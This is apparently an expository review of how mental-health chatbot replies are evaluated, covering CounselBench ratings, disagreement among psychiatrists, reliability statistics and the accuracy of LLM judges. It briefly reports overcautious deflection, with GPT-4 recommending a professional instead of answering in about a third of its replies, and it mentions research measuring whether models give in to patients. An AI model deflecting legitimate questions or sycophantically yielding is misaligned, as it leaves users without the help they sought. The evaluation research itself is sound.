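Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) hired 100 American mental-health practitioners for *CounselBench* through Upwork, a freelancing website, and verified each person's education, credentials or experience. Licensed counsellors and clinical social workers were the largest groups. Ten were psychologists and only one was a psychiatrist, which matters when a reply discusses medication.

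The rubric then needs a trial run. Eight people tested Li and colleagues' questionnaire over three rounds. Some were unsure whether a reply contained medical advice or factual errors, so the researchers added the option "I am not sure" to those two questions, because forcing people to guess would have added noise.

Raters should first calibrate by scoring practice replies, comparing their scores and discussing why they differ. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, spent 90 minutes on this with their three psychiatrists. The clinicians who rated transcripts for *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for high-risk mental-health conversations, also received training on its rubric. After calibration, raters should work alone. If they discuss the replies they are scoring, their agreement no longer shows that two clinicians would independently reach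 the same view.

Raters also shouldn't know who wrote a reply, because someone who distrusts chatbots may mark their replies down. Li and colleagues shuffled the replies and didn't tell the raters that any came from a language model. Such blinding may be incomplete, since some raters will recognise a chatbot's style.

For each question in CounselBench, the same five professionals rated all four replies, so an unusually strict rater lowered all four scores instead of making one model look worse. Each person rated 20 replies, which took a median of 82 minutes.

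A developer can't tell from a score of 2 whether to fix the tone or the facts, so Li and colleagues also asked raters for written reasons and for the exact sentences they objected to. The median rater wrote about 577 words of explanation. Written reasons also help researchers see who is reading carefully. Hidden control items, such as the irrelevant conversations that Flathers and colleagues mixed into their clinicians' review, can be used for the same purpose.

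### The CounselBench ratings

CounselBench uses 100 questions, five on each of 20 topics, including depression, parenting and grief. People posted them before 2022 on CounselChat, a public forum where verified therapists answer. For each question, Li and colleagues took the therapist's answer with the most upvotes and had three general-purpose models each write a reply as a professional therapist would. No reply could exceed 250 words. The researchers considered fine-tuned models such as MentaLLaMA but dropped them after a pilot because many of their replies were unusable.

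The study collected five ratings of each of 400 replies, for a total of 2,000 evaluations. Raters scored each reply for overall quality, empathy, specificity, factual consistency and toxicity, and said whether it contained medical advice that only a licensed professional should give.

| Source of the reply | Overall quality (1–5) | Ratings that flagged medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.29 | 14% |
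| GPT-4 | 3.28 | 7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.26 | 8% |
| Therapists on the forum | 2.60 | 17% |

Llama 3.3 also had the best scores for empathy, specificity, factual consistency and toxicity. About a third of GPT-4's replies recommended a professional instead of answering the question, which may explain both its modest quality score and its low rate of medical advice. All three models predate 2025, so their ranking is no longer very useful.

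The forum therapists received the most medical-advice flags, although they were the only ones in the table who could have held a licence. The raters were not told who wrote each reply, so they could not take this into account.

The raters also disagreed about what belonged in a reply. One GPT-4 reply to a person with obsessive-compulsive disorder mentioned that SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, are often the first medication used for it, and advised consulting a professional. One rater thought this was a good suggestion that needed a medical professional to follow it up. Another didn't say the information was wrong, but wrote that therapists should leave medication to doctors.

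Li and colleagues reported Krippendorff's alphas of 0.72 to 0.83, which is high for ratings of this kind. The formula is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where D_o is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same reply, and D_e is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the collection, whichever replies they belong to. Alpha is 0 when the two are equal.

Li and colleagues calculated alpha separately for each question and then averaged the results. Each question has only four replies, so each alpha could be very unstable, and the average doesn't show which questions raters disagreed on. A single alpha for all 400 replies would be easier to compare with other studies, and anyone can calculate it because the ratings are public.

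The published alphas also leave out the medical-advice question. The sentences that raters picked out suggest that agreement on specific faults was much lower than the alphas imply:

| Fault | Sentences flagged by at least one rater | Flagged by at least two | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 451 | 61 | 14% |
| Incorrect statement | 453 | 102 | 23% |
| Toxic language | 453 | 111 | 25% |

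These shares somewhat understate agreement, since two raters can object to the same fault but quote different sentences. Even so, when one of the five raters flagged a sentence for giving advice that required a licence, usually none of the other four did. A developer who removed every flagged sentence would mostly be removing sentences that only one rater had flagged.

Ratings also varied with the rater's experience. Li and colleagues compared ratings of 64 replies, each rated by people at every level of experience. Those with one to three years of experience gave an average empathy score of 3.58 and flagged medical advice in 19% of ratings. Those with more than ten years gave an average of 2.97 and flagged 8%. People with five to ten years flagged the least, at 2%, so more experienced raters were not consistently stricter or more lenient.

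### Three psychiatrists at odds

Jafari and colleagues wrote 90 prompts around ten ways a reply could do harm, such as supporting suicidal thoughts, going along with delusions or punishing ADHD-related behaviour. The prompts vary in severity and in how directly the person describes the problem. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 answered all 90, and three psychiatrists independently scored the 360 replies on eight factors, each from 1 to 5.

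The main measure of agreement was a form of the intraclass correlation called ICC(2,1). It assumes that a score depends on the quality of the reply, the rater's general strictness, and a remainder that includes the rater's particular reaction to that reply. If the variances of these three parts are σ²_reply, σ²_rater and σ²_rest, then

$$\text{ICC}(2,1) = \frac{\sigma^2_{reply}}{\sigma^2_{reply} + \sigma^2_{rater} + \sigma^2_{rest}}$$

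The 2 means that the statistical model treats the raters as a sample of the people who could have done the rating. The 1 means that the result describes a single rater's score. Under the guidelines that Jafari and colleagues used, a value below 0.40 is poor and a value of 0.75 or more is excellent.

| Factor | ICC(2,1) | Alpha | Rater A's average | Rater B's average | Rater C's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
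| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
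| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Agreement between raters falls in the poor range for every factor. It is lowest for Boundaries, which covers whether the reply is clear about the model's limits and recommends professional help. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 on this factor, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A gave a 4.

A negative alpha can mean that one rater is much stricter than another and that neither distinguishes much between replies, which is close to what happened with the ratings for boundaries. Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha there to mean that when one rater scored high, the others scored low, but a negative alpha doesn't show that. Suppose one rater gives 100 replies a 4 and another gives them all a 2. Two ratings of the same reply always differ by 2 points, so D_o (using squared differences) is 4. Two ratings drawn from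 the whole collection differ only about half the time, because they often come from the same rater, so D_e is about 2.01. Alpha is then 1 − 4/2.01, or about −0.99, even though these raters never ranked two replies in opposite orders.

In the published rubric for the two harm factors, 5 means no foreseeable harm and 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely. Jafari and colleagues instead treat higher scores as more harmful. They conclude that Rater C, whose averages were 4.73 and 4.78, saw the replies as more dangerous than the other two psychiatrists did, when under the rubric Rater C saw them as the safest. The rubric's version is much more plausible, since otherwise all three psychiatrists would have rated the average reply as close to likely to cause death or irreversible harm.

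Disagreement also varied with the subject of the prompt. Jafari and colleagues measured it as the average distance of the three scores from their mean. Scores of 3, 4 and 5 give a deviation of 0.67, while 4, 4 and 5 give 0.44. The deviation averaged 0.598 for prompts about suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. The difference between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant (p = 0.022), but it was only 0.137 points on a five-point scale. Replies about hallucinations had a slightly higher average deviation (0.602) than those about suicide, although Jafari and colleagues single out suicide and self-harm as the areas of greatest disagreement.

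Interviews after the ratings suggested why the psychiatrists differed. Rater A always considered first whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally rated harmless replies well even if they offered little else. Rater B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and considered a safe but cold reply a failure if it made someone close the chat. Rater C wanted replies to take account of the user's culture and to state explicitly that they came from an AI and not a professional. Almost none did, which explains why Rater C gave so many 2s.

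### How many raters would be enough

Averaging several people's scores cancels out some of their individual differences. If one rater's reliability is ρ, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Jafari and colleagues' ICC for all eight factors pooled was 0.269. For three raters, the formula gives 3 × 0.269 / (1 + 2 × 0.269) = 0.525, which is the value they report for the average of their panel. To find how many raters would reach a target reliability ρ*, we can rearrange the formula:

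$$k = \frac{\rho^*(1-\rho)}{\rho(1-\rho^*)}$$

Raising the ICC from 0.269 to 0.75 by averaging ratings takes (0.75 × 0.731) / (0.269 × 0.25) = 8.2 raters, which means nine in practice. For boundaries, where the ICC is 0.087, it takes 31.5 raters, which means 32.

Nine raters may be too few for a typical factor. The pooled ICC is higher than six of the eight individual values, whose average is about 0.21, and an ICC of 0.21 would require about twelve raters. Pooling can raise the ICC because raters may agree that the replies are generally better on one factor than another, which doesn't help decide which reply is better.

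CounselBench's raters took about four minutes per reply, including the time to write their reasons. At that pace, nine people each rating 360 replies would need about 220 hours in total, and 32 people would need almost 800.

These figures are for scores of individual replies. A developer who only wants to know which of two models is better can average scores over hundreds of replies as well as over raters. If the same people rate both models, a rater who is always one point stricter doesn't affect the comparison, although ICC(2,1) counts that strictness as disagreement. Low reliability matters far more when a developer uses each score to train a model or to decide whether a particular reply is safe.

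### Why the two studies differ

One likely reason is how much the replies varied in quality. Reliability depends on the size of the differences between replies as well as on how much raters disagree. Imagine raters whose scores for the same reply typically differ by about a point, giving a variance of 0.5 from the raters (σ²_rater + σ²_rest). They rate two sets of replies:

| Set of replies | Variance in quality | Variance from the raters | ICC |
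|---|---|---|---|
| From terrible to excellent | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 / 2.00 = 0.75 |
| All fairly good | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.15 / 0.65 = 0.23 |

The raters are equally consistent in both cases, but their reliability drops from excellent to poor because the replies differ less from one another. Statisticians call this range restriction.

For each question, CounselBench included an answer from a forum therapist and one from Llama 3.3. The average scores of these two sources were 1.69 points apart, so the replies covered a wide range of quality. The replies in the Stanford study probably varied less in quality, because they all came from chatbots, most of which were current at the time.

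Developers who compare a fine-tuned model with its base model may face the same problem, since the two can write very similar replies. Adding some very poor replies would raise the ICC, but the raters would be no better at distinguishing between the models. Developers would learn more by showing raters both replies side by side and asking which they prefer.

Range restriction can't account for all of the disagreement on boundaries, because Rater A's average was also 1.69 points above Rater C's, which is a large gap. The closest question in CounselBench was the one on medical advice, which the alphas exclude. CounselBench's raters seldom marked the same sentences as medical advice, so the two studies' results on boundaries may differ less than their headline figures do.

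The raters and the prompts also differed. Jafari and colleagues chose psychiatrists with different specialties and theoretical orientations, who are more likely to disagree than a group with similar training. They wrote prompts about serious risks, whereas most of the CounselChat questions concern everyday problems such as jealousy or stress at work. Li and colleagues left out some potentially distressing topics.

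Psychiatrists disagree about patients too. Jafari and colleagues note that in the field trials of DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, agreement between clinicians (kappa) ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. Those clinicians could question the patient, whereas someone rating a chatbot's reply has to imagine who will read it. Rater B pointed out that two raters may imagine different people.

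### Error or legitimate disagreement?

Researchers usually treat disagreement between experts as error and average the ratings. Jafari and colleagues argue that this is wrong when experts disagree for good reasons, because the average may match nobody's judgement. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) quotes Jafari as saying that it makes no difference whether there are three, ten or 1,000 experts.

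Averaging ratings from more experts makes the result more reliable. The Spearman-Brown formula implies that if two panels of 32 psychiatrists from the same population rated the replies for boundaries, their averages would be fairly close. But the formula can't show whether the average is the right standard. If half of psychiatrists believe a chatbot must always say it is an AI and the other half think a referral is enough, a very large panel will reliably give a score in the middle.

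Averaging the ratings can also hide a dangerous reply. Severity scores of 5, 5 and 1 have the same mean as 4, 4 and 3, but the 1 means that one psychiatrist thinks the reply could kill someone. A developer should want to read that reply whatever its average. Stanford HAI's article likewise recommends closer human review when experts disagree.

The boundaries ratings give the strongest evidence that these disagreements are legitimate. Rater C applied one standard consistently and could explain it, and 90 minutes of calibration had not removed the difference. But the rubric may have caused some of the difference. A 2 means "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", while a 4 requires a clear statement of the model's role and a recommendation of professional care when it is needed. A reply that recommends a doctor, makes no diagnosis and never mentions that it comes from an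 AI fits neither description. Rater C apparently focused on the missing disclaimer and Rater A on the appropriate referral.

Splitting the factor into two yes-or-no questions would probably help. One would ask whether the reply includes a statement that it comes from an AI, and the other whether it includes a diagnosis or treatment plan. Raters should mostly agree on the answers, even if they disagree about whether a chatbot needs a disclaimer. The developer could then decide openly how much a missing disclaimer should count.

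Some evidence suggests that clearer definitions improve agreement. In *Comparing Human and AI Therapists in Behavioral Activation for Depression*, Napiwotzki, Laue and colleagues (2025) had two licensed psychotherapists define every level of the rating scales together before rating answers separately. Their ICCs ranged from 0.55 for treatment adherence to 0.78 for empathy. But both raters specialised in behavioural activation, a treatment within cognitive behavioural therapy, so they may already have shared an outlook. The answers also varied widely, because some came from trainees and others from language models that scored over a point higher on empathy. The psychotherapists might have agreed less about chatbot replies that were more alike.

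Three psychiatrists are too few to settle the question, because each outlook belongs to one person and we can't separate a school of thought from that person's habits. The interviews also took place after the ratings, and people can give coherent explanations for choices they made less deliberately. The narrow confidence interval for the pooled ICC (0.245 to 0.293) probably reflects the large number of replies and gives little indication of how three other psychiatrists would have scored them.

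Stanford HAI reports that the researchers also polled over 100 psychiatrists at a conference, who were almost evenly split on safety, empathy and correctness. The split makes it less likely that the original three were unusual. But a quick poll without calibration can't show whether the psychiatrists disagreed on principle or interpreted the scales differently.

A better test would recruit perhaps ten psychiatrists with each outlook and measure agreement within and between the groups. If those who put safety first agreed with one another much more than with the rest, it would make sense to report a separate score for each outlook. If they disagreed as much among themselves as with the rest, the outlooks would explain little of the disagreement, and improving the rubric would be a better use of time.

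### Comparing chatbots with human therapists

In every study here that rated replies from both people and language models, the models scored higher. The most striking example is CounselBench, where the forum therapists scored 2.60 on overall quality, below all three models. Raters who gave the therapists' answers low marks often complained that the answers generalised or made assumptions without enough context, or had a dismissive or superficial tone.

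The therapists were writing informal answers on a public website, though, and couldn't ask the person anything before replying, while the models had instructions to respond as a professional therapist. Upvotes show what readers found helpful, which may differ from what clinicians consider good practice. So the result shows that Llama 3.3 wrote better forum posts than these therapists did, but not how the therapists perform with their own clients.

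Napiwotzki and colleagues' comparison has similar limits. Six models from 2024 averaged 4.33 out of 5 for empathy, and eight trainee psychotherapists averaged 3.14. After a workshop and five weeks with the course materials, the trainees averaged 3.64, while the models averaged 4.35 with the same materials in their prompts. The trainees took the first test with pen and paper. They had 90 minutes to answer 20 multiple-choice questions and ten case scenarios, each with three written parts. Language models can write several paragraphs in seconds, so time pressure on the trainees may account for part of the gap.

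More recently, Kamber, Brogna and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Companion*, used transcripts of real German sessions of acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT), which helps people accept difficult feelings and act on their values. Eleven raters, ten of them licensed therapists or psychiatrists, read a summary of the conversation so far and up to ten recent turns. They then rated the therapist's actual next reply and a reply generated by GPT-5.2, without knowing which was which.

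| Criterion | Therapist | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding (1–7) | 3.91 | 5.45 |
| Interpersonal effectiveness (1–7) | 3.49 | 5.23 |
| Collaboration (1–7) | 3.28 | 5.41 |
| Absence of unhelpful elements (1–7) | 3.38 | 5.10 |
| Overall (1–7) | 3.52 | 5.30 |
| Consistent with ACT | 38% | 90% |

The differences are large and statistically significant, but they come from only ten moments in five clients' therapy. Kamber and colleagues don't report how closely the eleven raters agreed. Seven of the raters had basic or no knowledge of ACT, so their judgments of whether a reply was consistent with ACT are weak evidence.

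The design also favoured GPT-5.2. Its replies averaged 84 words, and the therapists' averaged 30, across the 320 moments from which the researchers drew the ten. "And what happened then?" may be the right thing to say in a conversation, but it looks inadequate on the page next to a full paragraph. Kamber and colleagues acknowledge this and think GPT-5.2's apparent superiority probably reflects the method of evaluation.

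As on HealthBench, GPT-5.2 wrote only the next reply, so it also benefited from the therapist's earlier work. Limiting its replies to about 30 words would have shown how much of its lead came from length.

Experts rated the replies in these transcripts 3.52 out of 7 on average, even though the sessions were associated with a study in which the therapy had been highly effective. A low rating for an isolated reply may therefore be a poor measure of whether the therapy as a whole helps.

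## Using a language model as the judge

Many developers who can't pay clinicians to read thousands of replies use another language model to score them. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of judge models in healthcare, describes a test on summaries of patient records in which the judge took 22 seconds per summary and doctors took about ten minutes. The judge's scores also agreed well with the doctors' (ICC 0.82). Counselling replies are harder to judge than record summaries, and the results for them are much more mixed.

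### Setting up a judge

A judge is usually a general-purpose model. Its prompt contains the user's message, the reply to score, the rubric and a fixed answer format that lets a program collect the scores.

Judge prompts differ a lot in how much guidance they contain. For CounselBench, Li and colleagues had each judge score all six qualities of a reply at once and give no explanation. Each level of the scale had only a short label, such as "Good empathy". The judge in *TherapyGym* (2026), a system for testing therapy chatbots, receives a ten-turn conversation with criteria for all eleven items of the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale and example sentences for each skill. It returns eleven scores and four yes-or-no safety flags. Its skill scores had an average rank correlation of 0.56 with human raters' scores.

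A study of counselling by text shows how much the instructions can matter. Li, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Therapeutic Relationship between Counselors and Clients in Online Text-based Counseling*, collected 859 sessions between nine counsellors and 82 clients. Three experts scored 79 of them on the observer's version of the Working Alliance Inventory. Language models then scored the same sessions with increasingly detailed instructions, and the researchers calculated the correlation with the experts' scores:

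| Instructions | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Sonnet | GLM-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The questions only | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| The same general scale for every question | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| A description of every score for every question | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| The same, and the model must cite evidence | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

The detailed guidelines helped GPT-4 and Claude, but the general scale made little difference. The guidelines especially helped GPT-4 judge whether counsellor and client like each other, which is hard to do without knowing what to look for in a transcript. Revising the guidelines also improved agreement among the four people who developed them, whose ICC rose from 0.53 to 0.66 over three rounds.

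A correlation of 0.50 is still modest, since it accounts for only a quarter of the variance in the experts' scores. It is also imprecise. If the 79 sessions were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.31 to 0.65, but they came from only eight clients, so the real uncertainty is larger. The models are obsolete, but detailed guidelines take little effort and would be worth trying with newer models.

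GLM-4 gave almost identical scores each time it rated a session (an ICC above 0.99), but the correlation between its scores and the experts' never exceeded 0.47. A judge's consistency across repeated runs is therefore very little evidence that its scores are right.

The researchers also had GPT-4 score the sessions that no expert had rated. Its scores correlated at about 0.30 with the clients' own reports of how they were doing. This is useful evidence because the clients' reports didn't depend on the rubric or the experts who wrote it.

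### Checking a judge against clinicians

Clinicians should rate a sample of replies before seeing the judge's answers, and none of those replies should have been used to write or adjust the judge's prompt. In *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (2026), two clinicians instead reviewed examples that Claude Opus 4.5 had already tagged for stigma. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Opus against the clinicians' corrected tags, mainly because it missed some. But Opus may have had an advantage because the clinicians started from its tags.

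The developer should then report agreement separately for each quality, because a judge may assess one well and another poorly. Genovese and colleagues describe a study in which five open models judged answers to patients' medical questions. The models' labels matched the experts' 99% of the time on grammar but only 49% of the time on empathy.

A developer choosing between models also needs to know whether the judge ranks them in the same order as clinicians. Checking whether the judge catches dangerous replies takes a separate test, because a judge can rank models correctly while missing nearly every dangerous reply. If the sample has too few dangerous replies, researchers can write some and add them. In the study of medical answers, researchers wrote 35 plausible answers that contradicted the scientific consensus, and the five judges caught almost all of them.

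Finally, a second judge model should come from a different developer than the first. Genovese and colleagues report that in one experiment a GPT-4 judge scored GPT-3.5's summaries above human-written ones even when people preferred the human ones. A judge from the GPT family could also seriously overrate models such as MeChat, which may sound like ChatGPT because ChatGPT wrote their training dialogues.

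Judges can also favour longer replies, or the reply that comes first when they compare two. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) includes a simple check for the effect of order, which involves swapping the replies and counting how often the verdict changes.

### CounselBench's nine judges

Li and colleagues also had nine language-model judges, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, rate the 400 CounselBench replies that the professionals had already rated. Most gave higher scores than the professionals did. Scores were most inflated for factual consistency, where the judges often gave language models' replies perfect or near-perfect scores. All nine gave every reply the lowest possible toxicity rating, including those that professionals had marked as harmful or inappropriate.

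The judges also had to copy out any sentence that contained medical advice, an error or toxic language. Li and colleagues compared these with the sentences that at least two professionals had flagged. They report percentages for each source of replies, which convert to these totals:

| Fault | Sentences that professionals flagged | Middle-ranking judge caught | GPT-5 caught | Best judge caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
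| Medical advice | 61 | 10 | 8 | 17 (Llama 3.3) |
| Incorrect statement | 102 | 7 | 37 | 46 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |
| Toxic language | 111 | 0 | 1 | 3 (GPT-3.5) |

The 46 errors that Gemini 1.5 Pro caught were all in the forum therapists' replies. It caught none of the 27 errors in language models' replies, while GPT-5 caught eight. The percentages don't account for false alarms, so a judge that copied out every reply in full would have scored 100%.

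The judges may have failed on toxic language partly because their prompt did not define it. Li and colleagues define toxicity broadly enough to include stigmatising or dismissive language. Without that definition, a language model may label only insults and hate speech as toxic, while a counsellor may also apply the label to "just try to be positive". Adding the definition to the prompt would show how much of the failure this explains.

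Li and colleagues also conclude that the judges' rankings, except GPT-5's, diverged sharply from the professionals'. Their main example is weak. Every judge ranked Gemini 1.5 Pro above GPT-4 on overall quality and the professionals ranked it below, but the professionals' averages were 3.26 for Gemini and 3.28 for GPT-4, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.72).

### Accuracy, F1 and the base rate

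Li and colleagues then built a harder test, CounselBench-Adv. Ten of the professionals wrote 120 questions, each designed to provoke one of six faults: naming a medication, suggesting a therapy technique, speculating about symptoms, being judgmental, being apathetic, or making unsupported assumptions. Nine models answered every question, producing 1,080 replies. Five other professionals marked whether the replies contained the targeted fault.

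The models had different weaknesses. GPT-5 suggested a therapy technique in 85% of its replies to questions designed to elicit one, and named a medication in 47% of its replies to the medication questions. GPT-3.5 rarely did either, but 70% of its replies to the questions about apathy were apathetic.

Eight models then acted as judges, with a definition and an example of each fault. GPT-3.5 had the highest accuracy, 0.74, meaning that its verdict matched the professionals' for 74% of the replies. This sounds fairly good until we look at the base rate, the share of replies that actually had the fault. Averaged over the models and faults, it was about 26%, or roughly 285 of the 1,080 replies. A judge that never flagged anything would be right about the other 795:

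$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{795}{1080} \approx 0.74$$

No judge did better than this, although a judge that never flags anything is useless.

F1 is more informative because it ignores the good replies that a judge correctly leaves alone. It combines precision, the share of flagged replies that really are faulty, with recall, the share of faulty replies that the judge flags. If TP is the number of faulty replies flagged, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of faulty replies missed, then

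$$P = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

| Judge | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Never flags a reply | 0.74 | 0 |
| Flags every reply | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.70 | 0.50 |

A trivial judge that flagged every reply would have an F1 of 0.42, slightly above GPT-3.5 and well above GPT-4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best F1 and did better overall than either trivial judge. From its accuracy, its F1 and the base rate, we estimate that it caught about 162 of the 285 faulty replies and raised about 201 false alarms, which gives a kappa of about 0.29.

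Such a judge would be hard to use on ordinary conversations, where faults are presumably rarer. Suppose 100 of 10,000 replies are faulty and the judge makes errors at the same rates. It would flag about 57 of the faulty replies and about 2,500 good ones, and clinicians would have to read them all to find the faulty ones. The judge might raise fewer false alarms on questions that weren't written to provoke faults, but this would need testing.

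The professionals' labels are also uncertain. Li and colleagues describe 1,080 expert annotations for the 1,080 replies, which suggests that one person judged each reply. Since CounselBench's professionals rarely flagged the same sentences, a second professional may have agreed with the judge on some of its apparent errors on the adversarial set. Having several people label even 200 of the replies would show how high a score a judge could reasonably be expected to reach.

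### Seventy thousand ratings

Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*. Their MentalBench-100k dataset takes 10,000 single-turn exchanges from three counselling collections and adds replies from nine general-purpose models to each original reply, for a total of 100,000 replies. For MentalAlign-70k, three experts with psychiatric training scored all ten replies to 1,000 of the messages on seven attributes, from 1 to 5. Four judge models did the same, giving 70,000 ratings from each judge and 70,000 from the experts.

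Badawi and colleagues calculated two kinds of ICC. Absolute agreement falls if a judge is more generous than the experts. Consistency ignores such a difference as long as it is the same for every model:

$$\text{ICC}(C,1) = \frac{\sigma^2_{model}}{\sigma^2_{model} + \sigma^2_{rest}}$$

Suppose the experts give three models averages of 2, 3 and 4, and a judge gives them 3, 4 and 5. Consistency is perfect (1.00), but absolute agreement is only 0.67.

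These are the ranges over the four judges (GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash):

| Attribute | Consistency | Absolute agreement | Judge's average minus experts' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.48 to 0.84 | +0.25 to +0.77 |
| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.68 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.29 to 0.50 | +0.58 to +0.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.73 to 0.90 | 0.39 to 0.74 | +0.43 to +0.75 |
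| Understanding | 0.36 to 0.87 | 0.18 to 0.81 | +0.03 to +0.40 |
| Relevance | 0.31 to 0.73 | 0.14 to 0.74 | +0.05 to +0.43 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.60 | +0.12 to +0.25 |

The judges were most reliable on guidance and informativeness. On empathy they ranked the models well but scored them too high, with averages from 4.6 to 4.8 compared with the experts' average of about 4.0. Inflating every model's score by the same amount wouldn't affect a comparison of two models, but it would mislead a developer who had decided to release any model that scored above 4.5 for empathy.

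Even the high values don't measure how well a judge agrees with the experts on single replies, because Badawi and colleagues averaged each model's scores over the 1,000 conversations before calculating the ICC on at most nine averages. Averaging removes most of a judge's errors on individual replies. The consistency of 0.95 for guidance means that o4-mini's averages closely tracked the experts', but it could still have misjudged many replies. The estimates are also imprecise because there are so few models. The interval for GPT-4o's consistency on empathy runs from 0.33 to 0.89.

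For safety, by contrast, the low consistency may exaggerate how bad the judges are, because the experts' averages for the nine models ran only from 4.46 to 4.96, another case of range restriction. But o4-mini's average of 4.97 is close to what a judge would get by giving every reply a 5. Neither the averages nor the ICC can show whether it detected the few unsafe replies. To show that, Badawi and colleagues would need to report how many of the replies that experts scored 1 or 2 also got a low score from the judge.

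The attributes also conflict with other researchers' idea of a good reply. Replies score higher on Guidance when they give specific recommendations and next steps, but CounselBench-Adv counts suggesting a therapy technique as a fault. A judge that applied one rubric perfectly would therefore often be wrong under the other.

### Where judges do better

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected correlations between judges and experts from 13 studies. The correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. They were near the bottom of the range for open-ended counselling and near the top for some more structured tasks, such as scoring clinical skills.

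Narrow questions seem to be easier to judge. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), a study of simulated emergency-care conversations, two physicians decided whether a model had given in to the patient. They agreed with each other almost perfectly (kappa 0.94), and the majority verdict of three model judges agreed with them just as well (0.96 and 0.94). Agreement was lower on whether the model had refused appropriately (0.87 and 0.77), which requires an opinion about how it refused. A developer can therefore get more reliable verdicts from a judge by replacing "How safe is this reply?" with questions such as "Does the reply ask about suicidal thoughts?"

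Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also used specific criteria in ImpactBench, and their judge matched the majority of experts in 83.3% of reviewed cases. The kappa was 0.67, so the base rate explains much less of this result than of GPT-3.5's 74%.

Rankings can also be stable across judges. The three judges in HealthBench-Psych, each from a different developer, ranked the 20 models in nearly the same order. Judges don't always inflate scores, either. When GPT-4o rated responses to suicide risk in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), its most common disagreement with clinicians was to rate a response as having a high potential for harm when they rated it as best practice.

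High correlations from small studies need more careful interpretation. Kamber and colleagues found correlations of 0.72 to 0.86 between their judge's scores and those of the eleven professionals who compared GPT-5.2 with human therapists, although the two sets of scores differed in overall level. But there were only ten pairs of replies, and the professionals strongly preferred GPT-5.2's. Any judge that also preferred GPT-5.2 would get a fairly high correlation, even if it couldn't tell a good GPT-5.2 reply from a bad one. Calculating correlations separately for the GPT-5.2 replies and the therapists' replies would be a better test.

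### Matching the average clinician

Most of the judges so far are from 2025 or earlier. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, tested two newer ones, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, on GPT-5.6's replies to people who were venting or seeking advice on Reddit. The judges scored how far a reply soothed the person, reframed the situation, or endorsed the person's own view of events and of who was to blame. Two clinically trained raters independently scored 60 of the replies. Agreement here is a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones:

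| | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert with the other | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3.8-Max with the experts' average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with the experts' average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

On endorsement, both judges agreed more closely with the experts' average than the experts agreed with each other. This can happen even if the judges are no better than the experts, because averaging cancels some of each expert's error, whereas a comparison between two experts includes both experts' errors in full.

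We can see the size of the effect by treating kappa as a correlation. Let ρ be the agreement between two experts and r the correlation between the judge and whatever the experts have in common. The judge's expected correlation with the average of k experts is

$$r\,\sqrt{\rho_k}$$

Here ρ_k is the reliability of the average of k experts' ratings, given by the Spearman-Brown formula. For two experts with ρ = 0.40, ρ₂ is 0.57 and its square root is 0.76. A judge that perfectly captured the experts' common view would correlate at 0.76 with their average, even though the experts correlate at only 0.40 with each other. The real judges correlated at about 0.64 with the average, which implies an r of 0.85. A single expert's correlation with the common view is √0.40 = 0.63, so taken at face value the judges were closer to that view than either expert was.

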